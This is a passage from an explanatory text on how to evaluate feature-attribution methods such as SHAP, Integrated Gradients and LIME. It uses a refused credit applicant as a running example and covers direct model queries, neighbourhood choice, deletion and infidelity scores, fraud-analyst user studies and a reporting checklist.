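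The formula assumes that the whole stretch lies inside the range, so it is too optimistic when the output changes only at the far end, where half of the stretch lies outside. With ten features, the chance per query could then be 1,024 times smaller, and reaching 90% would take more than 22 million queries. An evenly spaced grid avoids this problem. Values 1%, 3% and 5% above the current one come within 1% of every point in the range, so running all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations finds any change of more than 1%.

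The output of a model built from decision trees jumps, so no bound L exists for it. But the output can change only at the trees' thresholds, so for a single feature, running the model once between each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives a complete answer.

An engineer can save queries more safely by narrowing the question than by changing features one at a time. An applicant who wants to know about her credit use needs to vary only one feature. Changing ten features one at a time would take only 50 runs, at five per feature, but it would miss effects that need two changes together, as in the earlier example of a bankruptcy and a recent default.

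Knowing L helps the engineer who queries the model, but it doesn't exempt complete and linear attributions from the impossibility result. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their proof also works for models of limited steepness.

Direct queries can also show whether an attribution method is good enough for a particular question. In the experiments that found SHAP and IG close to guessing, Bilodeau and colleagues measured how the output changed as they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that samples near the input did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data, though not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for a local slope to predict these changes well.

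A lender can repeat this comparison on its own model and past applicants. A method that passes may replace querying the model about every new applicant, with less computation. If none passes, the lender can still query the model.

### Choosing the neighbourhood before the method

Another approach treats an attribution as a simple model that approximates the real one. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear function g to the model f by minimising an average error over a set of inputs. The methods differ in the set of inputs they use, called the *neighbourhood*, and in whether g has to match the model's outputs or its slopes.

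| Method | Neighbourhood | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Inputs extremely close to the original | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | The input plus random noise | Outputs |
| IG | The line from a baseline of zero to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The end of that line, next to the input | Slopes |
| LIME | Masks, with more weight on those near the full input | Outputs |
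| KernelSHAP | Masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Outputs |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to the features instead of switching them off. DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation and full gradients don't fit this scheme.

Each method can be the best in its own neighbourhood and poor elsewhere. The earlier model outputs 3t up to t = 0.5 and 2 − t after that, and the input is t = 1. The plain gradient gives the line 2 − t, which is exactly right near the input but predicts 2 at the baseline, where the output is 0. IG gives the line t, which is right at the baseline and the input, but at t = 1.1 it predicts 1.1 when the output is 0.9.

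Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a *no free lunch theorem*. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the largest error of the best linear function over all inputs. In the example, every linear explanation is wrong by at least 0.5 for some t from 0 to 1. The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, but it means that nobody can say which method is best without choosing a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues make a related conjecture, that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple.

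Han and colleagues propose a rule for choosing among methods, called *model recovery*. If the model being explained is linear, the method must be able to return exactly that model for some setting of its neighbourhood. Suppose the model is 3x₁ and the input is x₁ = 2. The plain gradient returns 3, which is the model's coefficient. KernelSHAP with a baseline of zero returns 6, which is how much the output falls when x₁ is set to zero, but not the coefficient needed to predict the output at other values of x₁. The rule therefore favours slope methods for continuous features such as income, and mask methods for features such as words that are either present or absent.

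This rule is only a basic check. It concerns linear models, where a user can easily convert a contribution into a slope. It also doesn't determine how wide a neighbourhood the user needs.

The requirement can determine the neighbourhood. If the refused applicant might reduce her credit use from 85% to as low as 30%, her neighbourhood is the range between those values, with her other features fixed. The lender can run the model on values throughout the range, fit a line to some of the results and measure its error on the rest. Han and colleagues recommend this kind of separate check and know of no implementation of LIME that performs it. If the score falls and then rises within the range, the error will be large, and the lender should give her several scores instead of one slope.

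### Deletion and infidelity scores

Researchers often compare methods with automatic scores that involve no particular user. In a *deletion test*, they remove features from the input, from largest attribution to smallest, and record the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so the area under the output curve should be small. An *insertion test* starts from a baseline and adds features in the same order, and a good ranking should make the output rise quickly. Both tests usually depend only on the ranking.

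*Infidelity* also takes the size of the attributions into account. It measures how well they predict the effect of changing the input:

infidelity = average of [ Σ Iᵢ × Aᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here Iᵢ is the amount subtracted from feature i, Aᵢ is its attribution, and the average is over a chosen distribution of changes I. A lower score is better. For x₁ · x₂² · x₃, with the input (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), two distributions give these scores:

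| Change to the input | Plain gradient | IG | Baseline Shapley | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set one feature, chosen at random, to zero | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Set all three features to zero | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Occlusion performs best when one feature changes at a time, because it measures the effect of exactly that change. IG and Baseline Shapley perform best when all the features change together, because completeness makes their attributions add up to the total drop in output. The plain gradient does best when we lower one feature by only 0.01.

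The choice of which changes to make to the input, and how often, decides which attributions get the best infidelity scores. Sarpong and Commey explain that Yeh and colleagues, who proposed the score, derived the attribution with the lowest infidelity for any given distribution of changes, which is a least-squares fit to the effects of those changes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also treat evaluation scores as something to optimise when designing attributions, so a good score may only mean that someone designed the method for it.

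Deletion tests have a similar problem because they must replace a removed feature with some other value. Suppose the lender's scorecard adds up one term per feature, as in the loan table. We want to know how quickly the refused applicant's score recovers as we reset her features, starting with those that hurt her most. We can reset them to the ordinary customer's values or to those of the earlier customer who just passed and differs only in having missed one payment.

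| Order of resetting | Scores with the ordinary customer's values | Scores with the values of the customer who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Credit use, missed payment, account age, income | 0.63, 0.73, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.65, 0.60 |
| Credit use, account age, missed payment, income | 0.63, 0.65, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.63, 0.65, 0.65, 0.60 |

The first order comes from attributions that use the ordinary customer as the baseline, and the second from attributions that use the customer who just passed. Each order recovers the score faster when the test uses the same baseline as the attributions. The test can't determine which baseline is right, because running it requires choosing one.

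Removing features can also create inputs unlike any in the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers remove the top features from all the data, train a new model and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after removing random features. But the new model may behave differently from the one that refused the applicant. Suppose the old model relied on credit use and ignored an exact copy of that feature. A correct attribution would rank credit use first. With credit use removed, the new model could use the copy and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution would score poorly.

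Even a faithful score may not answer the user's question. Suppose a lender records an applicant's total bank deposits, which include occasional refunds, and has a separate field for refunds. Refunds alone don't help predict whether she will repay, but the model subtracts them from deposits to estimate her income. Researchers call such a feature a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME and IG among the methods that credit suppressors, and pixel flipping, a deletion test for images, has the same problem. This credit is correct for an engineer asking which features the model uses, but it would mislead someone asking which features are connected with repayment.

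Sarpong and Commey also cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the best method on one score was often the worst on another. Automatic scores are still useful when they are based on the changes the user cares about, as in Blattner and Spiess's tests of credit tools.

### Measuring what people do with the attributions

If an explanation must help people make better decisions, researchers can give people explanations and measure their decisions. Sarpong and Commey note that such tests with experts in real settings are rare, although they are often the most relevant to choosing a method.

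*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an early example from fraud review, compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter using real transactions, a model already in use and three fraud analysts. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average prediction. Its attributions add up to the total change from root to leaf, but they depend on the order of the splits. In the earlier tree with two good ratings, it gives 0.4 to whichever rating the tree checks first and 0.2 to the other, so it violates symmetry and implementation invariance.

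The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. They were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate. All three explanation methods recovered only some of that accuracy. Comparing the explanations only with the score condition would have shown an improvement, but not that the analysts were more accurate without the model. The analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied little from case to case.

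The study had only three analysts, and half of its cases were fraudulent, a much higher share than in most real work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested the same three methods in a setting closer to real use, again with three professional analysts. They also compared the methods with explanations from an improvised method, which should do worse if genuine attributions contain useful information. They found no evidence that any of the three methods added anything useful for the task.

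Professional analysts' time is expensive, so some researchers first try simulated users. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* (2023) used them on the same fraud task. When the simulated users saw only the explanations and not the transactions, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP did better than LIME. The study also measured how well the explanations matched the features analysts consider important. For fraudulent transactions, TreeInterpreter scored 2.21, TreeSHAP 2.15 and LIME 2.05, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Violating the axioms didn't put TreeInterpreter at a disadvantage here.

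These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because a much larger one appeared in April 2026. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the data and the model's score, and usually a bar chart of the four largest Shapley attributions with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity.

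The experiment compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in what replaces absent features. Participants didn't know which version they saw, and for some cases they saw no explanation. The table gives odds ratios, where a number above 1 means higher odds of a correct, clear or more confident answer. The baseline is no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the average explanation for clarity.

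| What replaces absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Values drawn evenly from a fixed range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values from real cases (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Values from real cases, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values typical given the present features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
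| Values from altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from real cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the versions reliably changed participants' accuracy. An error in the model's score affected accuracy far more than any explanation did. But several versions, especially those using average values, conditional values or altered cases, made participants clearly more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead people to rely too much on the model, though the experiment doesn't show that the explanations made people accept more wrong scores.

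All eight versions satisfy Shapley's axioms for their own value functions, so the axioms can't explain why people found some much clearer than others. The automatic scores didn't predict clarity either. The version that uses zeros did best on the deletion test, yet participants found it the most confusing. The version that uses cases with chosen outputs did best on the insertion test and concentrated the attributions on the fewest features, but it came second to last for clarity. Attributions concentrated on fewer features were also associated with lower confidence.

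Most participants weren't professional analysts, and the experiment couldn't show how people might learn to use explanations over months of work. Participants also saw close approximations of the attributions, because the team trained neural networks to estimate them so that every version would be equally fast. The accuracy estimates are imprecise too. Given the standard error for the clearest version, its true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a useful improvement is still possible.

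These experiments also tested only people who review cases. A refused applicant has a different task, and an explanation that doesn't help a fraud analyst might still help the applicant. A lender could show volunteers refusal explanations from different methods, ask which of two changes would raise the applicant's score more, and check their answers by running the model. The test should include a control group that sees the application and the decision but no attributions.

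### A checklist for one refusal

Whichever test a lender uses, others need to know exactly what the test checked. In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution. The table applies it to the refused applicant, using hypothetical results for an additive scorecard.

| Item | Report for the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Additive scorecard; estimated probability of repayment, 0.45 |
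| 2. Features and display | The five features in the loan table; positive and negative attributions, rounded to two decimal places |
| 3. Baseline | The ordinary customer, who scores 0.70 |
| 4. Absent features | They take the ordinary customer's values |
| 5. Path or combinations | Baseline Shapley, using all 32 combinations of features |
| 6. Axioms | Satisfies completeness, dummy, both versions of symmetry, linearity, implementation invariance and consistency; violates proportionality |
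| 7. Approximation | Exact, so no sampling error or random seed |
| 8. Sanity check | The attributions change greatly after retraining on shuffled repayment records |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0 for resetting any combination of features to the baseline; raising credit use by one percentage point changes its attribution by 0.004 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Comparing her with a customer who just passed could change the reasons |

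Adebayo and colleagues proposed the two tests mentioned in item 8. Replacing a model's parameters with random numbers, or retraining the model on shuffled outcomes, should change its attributions. Guided backpropagation fails both tests, which suggests that its pictures reveal little about what a network has learnt. A method must pass both tests, but passing doesn't show that its explanations are useful.

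With this report, another analyst could reproduce the attributions and see which choices they depend on. But the lender could fill in every item correctly and still not help the applicant. Sarpong and Commey call the first group of items "Specifying the Question", but they cover the model, the features and the baseline, not what the user wants to know.

The lender should therefore add her question to the checklist, with the result of a direct test. Suppose she asks whether using less credit would raise her score, and the scorecard is the earlier version whose term for credit use falls and then rises slightly. The lender changes only that field and runs the model again:

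| Credit use | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (now) | 0.45 | Refuse |
| 70% | 0.39 | Refuse |
| 60% | 0.45 | Refuse |
| 35% | 0.60 | Accept |

To get the loan, she would have to reduce her credit use to 35%, and stopping at 70% would only lower her score.
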